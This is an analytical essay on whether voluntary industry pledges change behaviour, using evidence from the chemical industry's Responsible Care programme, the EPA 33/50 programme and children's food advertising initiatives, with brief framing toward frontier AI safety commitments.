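# Whether voluntary safety commitments reach the developers who most need them

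## Who joins a voluntary safety programme, and how to tell whether it matters

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a firm makes about its conduct without being legally required to. Chemical manufacturers have promised to manage toxic substances more carefully than the law requires, and food companies have promised to limit some of their advertising to children. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, have promised to test those models for severe risks. Trade associations write some of these promises, and government agencies write others and invite firms to sign. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) puts the number of such programmes in environmental policy alone at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union.

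Unlike a statute on toxic emissions, which applies to every factory in the country, a pledge applies only to the firms that sign it. Careful firms may therefore sign while risky ones stay out, or risky firms may sign for the label and change little. The same concern applies to AI, where *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes developers' pledges as made by self-selected participants who are accountable only to themselves. Most of what researchers know about the problem comes from pollution control, because governments have made factories report their emissions whether or not they had joined a voluntary programme. The best measurements of the effect of joining come from the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

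### Why firms sign

Firms in one industry share a reputation. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that outsiders can rarely tell a clean chemical company from a dirty one. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the shares of other chemical firms also fell. A company with a good record therefore has a reason to pay to raise standards across the industry, but its smaller competitors can stay out and benefit from the better reputation for free. Prakash, in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, argues that the big chemical firms accept this because they expect most of the goodwill to come back to them.

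Fear of legislation is at least as strong a motive. Harrison reports in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that about two thirds of the businesses that answered a European Commission survey called the chance to avoid or postpone regulation the most important benefit of voluntary agreements. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence of the same motive among firms that joined, along with fear of boycotts and hope of gentler enforcement. Those firms did see fewer inspections, though the EPA had never explicitly offered that.

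Whether a pledge holds off legislation is less clear. In experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2017) found that modest voluntary programmes weakened demand for strict rules in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Kim, Macey and Underhill (*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, 2023) showed more than 2,800 Americans real pledges by Coca-Cola and Walmart and found hardly any effect. When they repeated the earlier whole-industry test, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, and only among some participants. They tested only the public, so pledges may still have more effect on officials and activists.

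A single firm can also volunteer in order to bring about regulation. The economist Thomas Lyon, writing in the magazine Regulation (2003), gives the example of DuPont, which offered in 1988 to stop making CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Many observers credited the offer with the tightening of the international CFC treaty two years later. DuPont was well ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes.

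Some promises require almost nothing new from a firm because it already keeps them or was about to. Companies in 33/50 could count cuts they had made since 1988, three years before the programme existed. A Canadian counterpart let each facility pick its own base year, and Harrison notes that roughly half of the reductions claimed by the end of 1998 predated the launch. Some managers do sign because they think it right. Members of Performance Track, an EPA scheme for environmental "leaders", stood out for how much their managements cared about environmental excellence, but one would expect such firms to behave well without a scheme.

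Poor performers may join a voluntary programme to protect themselves. Lenox points out that membership can serve as evidence of due diligence in a lawsuit and can hide a bad record behind the industry's good name. If nobody checks on members or expels the worst of them, a company can get this protection just by signing up.

### Two opposite selection effects

A selection effect is a difference between signatories and non-signatories that existed before the programme and shaped who joined. If careful firms are the ones that join, signatories will look better than non-signatories from the start, even if the programme changes nothing. If worse performers are more likely to join, because the label is worth more to them and joining requires little of them, the effect is called adverse selection.

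Voluntary programmes can attract either the cleaner or the dirtier firms in an industry. Lenox describes a comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Lenox suspects that this explains the difference, but four programmes are too few to be confident.

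Dirty firms cause the harm, so their joining a voluntary programme is not bad news in itself. Mexico's Clean Industry Program tended to attract larger, dirtier plants with a history of fines. It required them to hire outside auditors and fix what the auditors found, in return for two years without inspections. After those two years, members and non-members were equally likely to be fined. Coglianese and Nash regard this as a possible success, since the members may have started out worse than the non-members.

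### What a programme removes

Coverage is the share of total harm that signatories account for, which can differ widely from the share of firms that sign. Only 13 percent of the companies the EPA approached joined 33/50, but Harrison's figures imply that these participants accounted for nearly three fifths of all releases in 1990. They cut their own releases by 55 percent between 1990 and 1995, and that cut equalled 32 percent of all companies' 1990 releases.

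Compliance is how fully signatories keep their promise, and stringency is how much harm the promise would remove if they kept it in full. German industry complied well with a pledge of doubtful stringency. In 1995 it pledged to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 percent from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 it had met most of its commitments. Cement was the only industry with enough historical data to compare this with earlier progress. According to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, cement's fuel efficiency improved about as fast under the pledge as it had over the previous two decades.

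A programme needs all three. Bang, Hovi and Skodvin (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, make this argument about climate treaties, using the Kyoto Protocol as their example. Every country that still had a Kyoto target at the end of the first period met it. But the countries with targets produced less than 20 percent of global emissions, and by 2012 the global total was about 50 percent above its 1990 level.

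Some harm also shifts to non-signatories or to products that the promise does not cover, which is called displacement. Harrison gives a related example from Canada's register of toxic releases, where reporting is compulsory. Between 1993 and 1998 the weight of on-site releases fell by 30 percent, but after adjusting for toxicity, releases rose by 9 percent because the mix became more toxic.

Put together, these give a working formula:

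harm removed = coverage × compliance × stringency, less displacement

In a hypothetical industry, ten firms together cause 100 units of harm a year, and a promise would halve the harm of any firm that kept it. In one scenario the four most careful firms sign, and in the other the three worst do.

| | Four careful firms sign | Three worst firms sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harm they cause (coverage) | 20 units | 60 units |
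| Compliance | 90% | 10% |
| Stringency | 50% | 50% |
| Harm removed, before displacement | 9 units | 3 units |
| Harm left | 91 units | 97 units |

The first programme can report excellent compliance while 91 units of harm remain, 80 of them from firms that never signed. Perfect compliance by its four careful members would remove only one more unit. The three worst firms would remove as much harm as those four if they complied at just 30 percent, and 27 units if they complied at 90 percent. If some customers moved from the careful firms to less careful competitors and this added two units of harm, the first programme's net reduction would fall from 9 units to 7.

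The nine-unit cut may overstate the programme's effect even without any displacement. Additionality is the part of signatories' good conduct that would not have happened without the programme. If the careful firms had already planned cuts worth six of the nine units, the programme accounts for only three. The second programme also accounts for three if its members would otherwise have done nothing.

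The formula is rough, partly because its terms affect one another. A tougher promise may deter firms from signing or tempt signatories to break it. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which the programmes with the greatest rewards attract the fewest members, because governments attach demanding entry conditions to them. Bodansky similarly argues in the Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015) that making a treaty promise legally binding may improve compliance but reduce participation or ambition. The formula also assumes that harm adds up firm by firm, which fits air pollution better than a severe risk that one firm can cause alone.

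### Separating selection from effect

The 33/50 programme shows how a headline figure can overstate a programme's effect. By 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals had fallen by 55 percent from their 1988 level, which the EPA and many others cited as a success. Harrison calculates that the reduction falls to 40 percent when cuts made before the programme began are excluded, and to 27 percent when cuts by firms that never joined are excluded as well. Those firms had also reduced their releases substantially. If participants would have done as well without the programme, it accounts for a reduction of 9 percent of 1988 releases, or 11 percent of 1990 releases.

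Even that remainder may owe something to selection, because firms that were going to make deep cuts anyway had every reason to sign up and take the credit. If future members were already improving faster than other firms, faster improvement after joining is little evidence that the programme worked. A fair comparison follows signatories and non-signatories of similar size, in the same line of business and under the same laws, from before the programme began. The laws matter because a treaty required firms to phase out two of the 17 chemicals, both ozone-depleting substances, and those two accounted for 27 percent of the reductions after 1990. Coglianese and Nash cite a later analysis in which the programme's apparent benefits in the chemical industry disappeared when those two were excluded.

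Similar-looking firms can still differ in ways that no dataset records, such as how much the chief executive cares. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that led some firms to join but did not otherwise affect their behaviour. If an agency had mailed invitations to a random half of an industry, more firms in that half would join, and the programme would explain a later gap in emissions between the two halves, since only chance had divided them. Real instruments rarely meet this standard. A firm's dealings with its regulator, for example, may affect both whether it joins and how much it pollutes.

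Corrections of this kind can also hide real effects. Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that the usual two-stage models, which first predict who joins and then estimate the effect of joining, may remove the mechanisms through which a programme works. For example, if a programme succeeds by winning over managers, a model that treats their enthusiasm as a pre-existing trait will estimate that the programme had no effect. A finding of no effect therefore also calls for some caution.

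All these methods need data on firms that did not sign, and reliable data is often scarce even for those that did. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) call the shortage of credible data the main difficulty in assessing such programmes, and point to evidence that companies slanted their voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions. Harrison notes that of 137 voluntary agreements the European Commission studied in 1997, 118 did not require firms to report the results of their monitoring, and 47 required no monitoring at all.

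A compliance score for signatories alone cannot show whether a voluntary programme matters, even if it is honestly reported, because it includes no non-signatories or earlier period for comparison and does not measure how hard the promise was to keep. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares using such a score to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, according to *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000), international whaling treaties for most of their history set catch quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect, though the Soviet Union turned out to have falsified its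 figures.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a pledge about sugary cereal and a pledge about frontier AI.

1. Who signed, and how did they behave before they signed?
2. How much of the harm did they account for? A count of firms, or even of market share, is only a stand-in for this.
3. Did they comply, who checked, and how much did the promise ask of them beyond what they were doing already?
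4. What did non-signatories do? They may have improved at the same pace, carried on as before, or picked up the business that signatories gave up.
5. Could anyone reach the non-signatories? That takes either a backstop, meaning a public authority or law that can act when a firm refuses or breaks a voluntary promise, or a gatekeeper, a firm such as a retailer or app store that others need in order to reach customers and that can impose a standard on them.

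## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Economists have separated the effect of Responsible Care from selection more carefully than anyone has for a pledge on children's media or AI. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade association (now the American Chemistry Council), started the programme in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

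Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes dealt with pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning with local communities, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They required firms to put practices in place but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met it by using less office paper.

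Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant who tallied the scores knew how individual members were doing. In 1996 the association's board began to pass the names of laggards to one of its committees, and board and staff members urged those firms to do more. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone. Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it limits how far competitors may punish one another.

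### Who joined

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's compulsory register, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's total with the total they expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. They measured how well known each firm was by asking MBA students whether they recognised its name or brands.

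Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that did most of their business in chemicals were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than expected for their size and sector, and they tended to work in more polluting sectors. King and Lenox acknowledge that some members may have appeared to pollute more only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

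Only 130 firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. Their share of the pollution was probably larger, because their plants were bigger and dirtier than average.

The lack of expulsions may help explain why dirtier firms joined. In Lenox and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade-association programmes, described earlier, those that avoided adverse selection had expelled members.

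According to Nash, associations in these industries treated their members differently under their codes. The National Association of Chemical Distributors suspended several companies that missed the 1992 deadline for their first self-assessment. It ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more after it voted for on-site audits in 1998, all because the companies refused an outside review. Nash also lists expulsion as a sanction under the forestry industry's code. The textile industry had not yet set up any outside verification.

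Another difference is that chemical manufacturers had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in their association, whereas textile firms could choose whether to sign the textile code. About a third signed, and these firms tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own, so customers may have partly determined which firms signed.

### What membership did to pollution

Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the years that King and Lenox studied, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison, members improved more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between firms, but that test had little statistical power because it relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

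After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by roughly 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's benefit, because some of that benefit shows up among non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Their instruments relied on the fact that a firm joins the programme as a whole, while each of its plants has its own neighbours and regulators.

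An earlier version of the paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its membership also covers a plant in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. If the Louisiana plant then changes relative to a similar plant whose owner had less reason to join, the programme is more likely to be the cause.

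This works only for firms with several plants. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two other facts about each plant: whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in the plant's branch of the industry.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so by this estimate joining offset nearly four years of that decline.

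That figure warrants caution. The Dow argument depends on the assumption that what a firm learns at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which is awkward because the programme was partly meant to spread good practice. The result also depends on the sample and the measure. In the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee, the average effect was not statistically significant, with a likely range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase.

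That version does show how much selection can distort a simple comparison. Before the correction, membership was associated with about 20 percent more pollution per employee. After it, the gap was only 3 to 5 percent, so most of the original gap came from which firms joined.

All this makes it unlikely that Responsible Care cut its members' pollution much. It is less certain that membership made them pollute more, but King and Lenox suggest it could, because a firm that joins to escape outside pressure may make less effort once that pressure eases.

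### Why accidents were different

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran a companion study of accidents, with a very different result. It covered 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Their instrument this time was regulatory pressure over pollution, which could push a firm to join the programme but should not directly affect its plants' accident rate.

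They also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching cannot correct for differences that the data do not record, so it would understate the benefit if accident-prone firms were more likely to join. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year. For comparison, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the losses from accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Both methods showed a reduction in accidents, but its size is uncertain.

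The most likely explanation for the contrast is that a firm bears much of the damage from its own accidents. An explosion can wreck its plant, stop production, injure its workers and lead to lawsuits. Routine emissions mostly harm people who live nearby. A manager who learns a better way to prevent explosions therefore has a reason to use it even if nobody checks, but may save money by ignoring a way to cut emissions. King and Lenox similarly argue that an association can most easily spread good practices that also benefit the firm.

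Other members also stood to gain, since one company's accident could harm them all. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm an accident did to other chemical firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its programme. This fits the explanation that self-interest caused the drop in accidents, but does not establish it. The two codes may also have differed in how much they required of firms.

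### Outside certification

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The new system began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

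*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

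The finding on accidents is what one would expect if members already had their own good reasons to follow the safety codes. It is consistent with the earlier estimate of a large benefit, because Li and colleagues measured only the effect of adding certification to the existing programme.

The result for pollution is more disappointing, but the auditors checked whether a firm had a management system for setting goals and working towards them, not whether its emissions had fallen by any particular amount. Nash also reports that about half of the members had already been through a voluntary review by July 2000, so certification changed less for them.

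By 2002, government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft of the pollution study. Much of what auditors could certify was therefore already compulsory. The draft showed some signs of lower emissions among members in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have worked slowly, but the published study found no effect on average.

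The Responsible Care studies and the four-programme comparison suggest that checks and the threat of expulsion largely determine who joins. Whether members then behave better depends more on whether they gain from complying. An outside authority can change what they gain. King and Lenox give the example of the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

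### Reaching firms outside the programme

The association had no power to make chemical manufacturers outside it accept its standard. Lenox notes that antitrust law stops firms from boycotting competitors for this purpose. Legal requirements could apply to those manufacturers directly, and over the 1990s they increasingly did.

Members had much more power over the companies that distributed their chemicals. Responsible Care required them to audit their distributors' safety and environmental practices, and they could switch distributors if they did not like what they found. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized member firms, all of which said they demanded much more of distributors than before. A few had dropped distributors that fell short.

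Distributors soon grew tired of facing a different audit from every supplier. Their association's stricter code, which required outside reviews, was partly an attempt to replace these audits with one. Distributors therefore had a reason to comply, since doing so saved them trouble and kept their suppliers. Manufacturers had no similar incentive to deal with their own pollution. Nash concludes that environmental codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, but she had no data on whether the distributors' code had reduced pollution or accidents.

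## Pledges on food advertising to children

Television ratings cover food companies that signed a pledge and those that did not, just as the Toxics Release Inventory covers both kinds of chemical plant. Researchers have used the ratings to follow the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI), an American programme in which companies promise to limit what they advertise to children. Unlike the chemical studies, these studies do not correct for selection, but they show what each company advertised and on which channels.

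The Council of Better Business Bureaus, a business group that runs self-regulation schemes, founded the Children's Food & Beverage Advertising Initiative in 2006 with ten companies, including Coca-Cola, Kellogg, Kraft and McDonald's. They were responding to calls from the Institute of Medicine and the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices advertising, for the industry to do more about childhood obesity, according to BBB National Programs' *Children's Food & Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI)*. BBB National Programs, the Council's successor, now runs the initiative, which has 21 members. It also runs the Children's Advertising Review Unit, which oversees advertising to children in general.

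### What the companies promised

Each member either stops advertising food to children or advertises only products that meet certain nutrition criteria. As of 2016, seven of the 18 members, including Coca-Cola, Hershey and Mars, had promised to stop.

Both promises apply only to "child-directed" media. For most of the programme's history, that meant television shows whose audience was at least 35 percent children under 12. A company could advertise a sugary drink during a family show whose audience was 30 percent children without breaking its promise, however many children were watching. Members lowered the threshold to 30 percent in 2020, and BBB National Programs announced in *Companies Agree to Expand Age Coverage* (2022) that members would also count 12-year-olds.

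At first, each member company wrote its own nutrition criteria. Healthy Eating Research's *Assessing the Public Health Impacts of the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising* (2021) reports that in 2011 the members agreed on uniform limits for calories, saturated fat, sodium and sugar in each food category, effective at the end of 2013, and that a tighter version followed in January 2020. The 2020 version lowered the sodium limit in 13 of 17 categories, according to Range and Fentonmiller's *Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative Annual Report 2024* (2025).

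The tightening required little change. Healthy Eating Research estimated from 2017 shopping records that companies would have had to reformulate about 21 percent of the products on their approved list. If they had, and families had bought the same products, each person in a household with young children would have bought 0.033 grams less added sugar a day. The listed products together supplied only about 1 percent of the calories these households bought.

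A company could also list one variety of a brand and leave out the others. For example, General Mills' original Lucky Charms cereal was on the 2017 list, but the Honey Clovers variety was not. Advertising the original may well have helped sell Honey Clovers too.

### Kept promises and poor food

Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015) compared food advertisements on popular children's programmes in 2007, before the pledges took hold, with a similar sample from 2013. Every member had met its own nutritional standards, but 80.5 percent of the foods advertised in 2013 were in the poorest nutritional category, compared with 79.4 percent in 2007. Those percentages include non-members' products, but Medical Xpress (2015) reports that most of the members' products were in the poorest category too. Many companies classed a product as healthy once they had removed a small part of its undesirable ingredients.

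The 2013 sample came just before the uniform criteria took effect, so the study tests the standards that companies wrote for themselves. Members did better under the common rules. In *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (2024), Powell, Leider and colleagues judged packaged foods and drinks against guidelines that four federal agencies drafted in 2011. In 2013, 95 percent of the members' advertisements that children aged 6 to 11 saw on children's programmes were for products too high in fat, sugar or sodium. That share fell to 61 percent in 2018 and 51 percent in 2022. For non-members it was 90 percent in 2013, 87 percent in 2018 and 79 percent in 2022.

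Members improved much more than non-members, and most of their improvement came before the 2020 tightening. Cereal changed the most. But half of what members advertised on children's programmes still failed the federal guidelines. Powell and colleagues also cite research in which members had advertised only 35 percent of their listed products on children's television, and these were less nutritious than the rest.

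BBB National Programs continues to report excellent compliance, which Range and Fentonmiller put at 99.4 percent of members' television advertisements in 2024. An advertisement complies if it is for an approved food or if under-13s make up less than 30 percent of the programme's audience. Few members still advertise on children's channels, so nearly all their advertisements pass because of their audience. The compliance rate would be high even if members ignored the nutrition criteria on the few children's programmes they still use.

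### Advertising by non-members

The Rudd Center's *FACTS 2017* (2017), a report by food-policy researchers at the University of Connecticut, has the most detailed figures on non-members. It counts how many food advertisements an average child saw on television in a year. That number is only a stand-in for harm to children's diets, but it allows a direct comparison of members with non-members.

| Food advertisements seen per child aged 6 to 11 | 2007 | 2016 | Change |
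|---|---|---|---|
| Members, on children's television | 1,757 | 898 | −49% |
| Members, on other television | 1,463 | 1,320 | −10% |
| Non-members, on children's television | 591 | 383 | −35% |
| Non-members, on other television | 708 | 1,422 | +101% |
| Total | 4,519 | 4,023 | −11% |

The pledge applied only to child-directed programmes. Members placed 71 percent of the food advertisements that these children saw in 2007, but members' advertisements on children's television made up only 39 percent of the total.

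By 2016, a child saw about 1,000 fewer food advertisements a year from pledge members and about 500 more from non-members, so the increase offset half of the reduction. For children aged 2 to 5, it offset about four fifths.

Displacement does not explain the figures well. If non-members had taken over the slots that members gave up, their advertising on children's television should have grown, but it shrank by a third. All their growth came on general television, where the pledge did not restrict members either. Adults also saw 29 percent more food advertisements on television than in 2007. Much of the increase came from fast-food chains that seem to have been advertising more to everybody.

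A few non-members did advertise directly to children. In 2016 Chuck E. Cheese's, a chain of pizza restaurants with arcade games, and Topps, a candy maker, each showed more advertisements to viewers of children's television than all but four CFBAI members did. Children under 6 saw more advertisements for Chuck E. Cheese's than for any other food, drink or restaurant brand.

By contrast, eight smaller confectionery companies, though not Topps, joined a sister programme in 2016 and promised not to advertise to children at all. They kept that promise, but it changed almost nothing because, as the Rudd Center points out, they had done little such advertising beforehand.

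Children were also watching less television. Between 2013 and 2016, viewing time fell by 15 percent for preschoolers, 20 percent for children aged 6 to 11 and 30 percent for those aged 12 to 14. The Rudd Center compares these figures with declines of 4, 11 and 14 percent in the food advertisements each group saw, but those declines cover 2007 to 2016. Powell and colleagues found that, from 2013 to 2016, the two younger groups each saw 13 percent fewer food advertisements, a smaller drop than in their viewing. The drop in viewing could therefore account for the entire decline in the advertisements they saw during those years.

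According to research cited by Range and Fentonmiller, members still placed 79 percent of the food advertising on children's channels in 2021. That figure leaves out restaurants, most of which have never joined.

### Members and non-members in Canada

Sixteen companies started a Canadian version of the programme in 2007, under the industry-funded body Advertising Standards Canada. Potvin Kent, Dubois and Wanless compared 17 corporations that took part with 35 that did not. They had 272 children aged 10 to 12 in Ontario and Quebec keep a week-long viewing diary. They also recorded 32 stations and analysed every food promotion in 99.5 hours of the children's preferred viewing.

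Members ran significantly more promotions than non-members, and they used media characters and repetition more often. Their products contained more fat, sugar, sodium and calories per 100 grams, and a larger share of their promotions were for "less healthy" food.

The study shows that joining was no sign of healthier advertising, but it does not establish that joining made companies' advertising worse. The comparison has no earlier measurement, and companies that advertise sugary food heavily to children had the most reason to sign. Responsible Care similarly attracted more polluting firms. Some of the children's favourite programmes may also have fallen outside the pledges.

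*The effectiveness of the food and beverage industry's self-established uniform nutrition criteria* (Potvin Kent, Smith and colleagues, 2018) sampled Toronto programmes with an audience at least 35 percent children in May 2013 and May 2016, before and after Canadian members adopted uniform nutrition criteria. Under a British scoring system, the "less healthy" share of members' advertisements fell from 93 to 79 percent, about the same as the share for non-members, which stayed at 80 percent. Of the 26 products on the members' approved list, 10 were sweetened cereals, including Froot Loops.

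The same researchers found 32 advertisements from members for candy, chocolate and a soft drink, which the members had promised not to advertise to children. Advertising Standards Canada had found no violations in its 2016 spot checks, which covered 48 hours of programmes on three children's channels, but the advertisements in the study ran on other channels or at other times. The companies could answer that they buy slots based on forecasts and had not expected so many children to be watching. Even so, compliance looks less certain in Canada than in the United States. A newer Canadian code, described in Ad Standards' *Responsible Advertising of Food and Beverage Products to Children*, relies on advance approval of advertisements and on complaints.

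### The industry's 98 percent

BBB National Programs argues that critics rely on old data. Its *Food Advertising to Children Has Changed. Good Policy Requires Recognizing That* reports that children aged 6 to 11 saw 1,745 food advertisements on child-directed television in 2013 and only 52 in 2022. It attributes the drop mainly to a 98 percent fall in advertisements from members, and denies that the drop happened because children stopped watching television.

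The figures are correct, and they match those of Powell and colleagues, who also counted non-members' advertisements.

| Food advertisements seen on children's programmes per child aged 6 to 11 | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,293 | 555 | 27 |
| Non-members | 452 | 387 | 25 |

Non-members' advertisements fell by 94.5 percent without any pledge. If members' advertisements had fallen at the same rate, a child would have seen about 71 of them in 2022 instead of 27, and nearly all of their 98 percent fall would still have occurred.

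By 2018, members' advertisements had fallen by 57 percent and non-members' by only 14 percent. This gap is the best evidence that the pledge reduced advertising, though some of it may come from differences between cereal makers and restaurants. After 2018, both groups' advertisements nearly disappeared from children's programmes.

The time that children up to the age of 8 spent watching traditional television also fell by more than half between 2013 and 2020, while their total screen time rose by 25 percent. Range and Fentonmiller correctly reply that food advertising on children's programmes fell faster than viewing did, but the same was true of advertising by non-members. Both groups probably saw less point in paying to advertise on channels that children were leaving.

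A fall in the number of advertisements aired is harder to attribute to a shrinking audience than a fall in the number children saw. Range and Fentonmiller report that airings of members' advertisements on children's networks fell by about 73 percent between 2023 and 2024, while airings by all food companies fell by about half. Their figures imply that non-members' airings fell by roughly a fifth, so non-members again did not replace the advertising that members cut. The share of members directing any food advertising at children fell from over 75 percent in 2011 to under 25 percent in 2024.

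Members' share of food advertisements on children's television fell partly because CFBAI lost Kellogg's cereal brands. When Kellogg split in late 2023, its snack business, Kellanova, joined CFBAI, but its cereal business, WK Kellogg, was not a member in 2024. Members placed 30 percent of those advertisements that year, and would have placed 40 percent with WK Kellogg's brands included.

In 2022 a child aged 6 to 11 still saw more than 1,000 food advertisements on television. About 95 percent of them ran outside children's programmes, up from just under half in 2007.

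It is harder to say how much of the advertising moved online. Range and Fentonmiller cite research on mobile devices in which the typical young child saw no food advertisements on a given day, and only a fifth saw more than one instance of food marketing. But BakeryandSnacks' *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026) mentions research in which two thirds of children saw branded content for candy, fast food and other unhealthy products on YouTube. Both findings can be true, because a video can show a brand even if the company didn't pay for an advertisement.

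The newest estimate is much higher. *US Children Bombarded By Online Junk Food Marketing* (Thompson, 2026) describes a study that found American children and teenagers were exposed to nearly 4,000 food-marketing messages a year on digital platforms, 92 percent of them for unhealthy products. A child aged 6 to 11 saw about as many food advertisements on television in 2016, although the studies cover different ages and count different things. Since January 2026, CFBAI members' pledges have also covered newer digital media, including streaming platforms and podcasts, but it is too early to judge the effect.

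### Gatekeepers and legislators

BBB National Programs can expel a member that repeatedly breaks its pledge or, in extreme cases, refer it to regulators. It has no comparable power over companies that never joined, but some media companies do. SuperAwesome, a large publisher of digital content for children, accepts food advertising only for products that meet CFBAI's nutrition criteria, whether or not the advertiser is a member. Google refuses all food advertising on YouTube Kids and on videos marked "made for kids". These policies also restrict non-members, but mostly within the same kind of media that the pledge already covers.

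The Childhood Diabetes Reduction Act, a bill in Congress, would bar every company from directing advertising for many unhealthy foods at children and would require warning labels on those foods. It would also restore the FTC's power to issue broad rules on children's advertising, according to BBB National Programs' *Senate Committee Advances Childhood Diabetes Reduction Act* (2026). A Senate committee approved the bill 12 to 10 in July 2026. An earlier version died in 2024, according to FoodNavigator's *UPF legislation raises stakes for food labeling and child-directed marketing* (2026). This one will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

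BBB National Programs uses the 98 percent figure to argue against the bill's advertising ban and asks lawmakers to encourage more companies to join CFBAI instead. In New York, a narrower bill on marketing unhealthy food to children failed in June 2026, according to CSPI's *NY Legislature Fails to Advance Child Food Marketing Protections* (2026).

Compulsory rules can have the same gaps as voluntary ones. Quebec has banned commercial advertising to children under 13 since 1980. Potvin Kent and colleagues note that children there still see many food advertisements aimed at teenagers and adults, and that the products are only marginally healthier than those advertised to children elsewhere in Canada.

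### Missing firms or weak promises

The Rudd Center's figures for 2016 suggest that weak pledges limited CFBAI more than voluntary participation did, although the Center called voluntary participation the "most consequential limitation" of the programme. If every non-member had joined that year and stopped advertising on children's television altogether, a child aged 6 to 11 would have seen 383 fewer food advertisements, about a tenth of the total.

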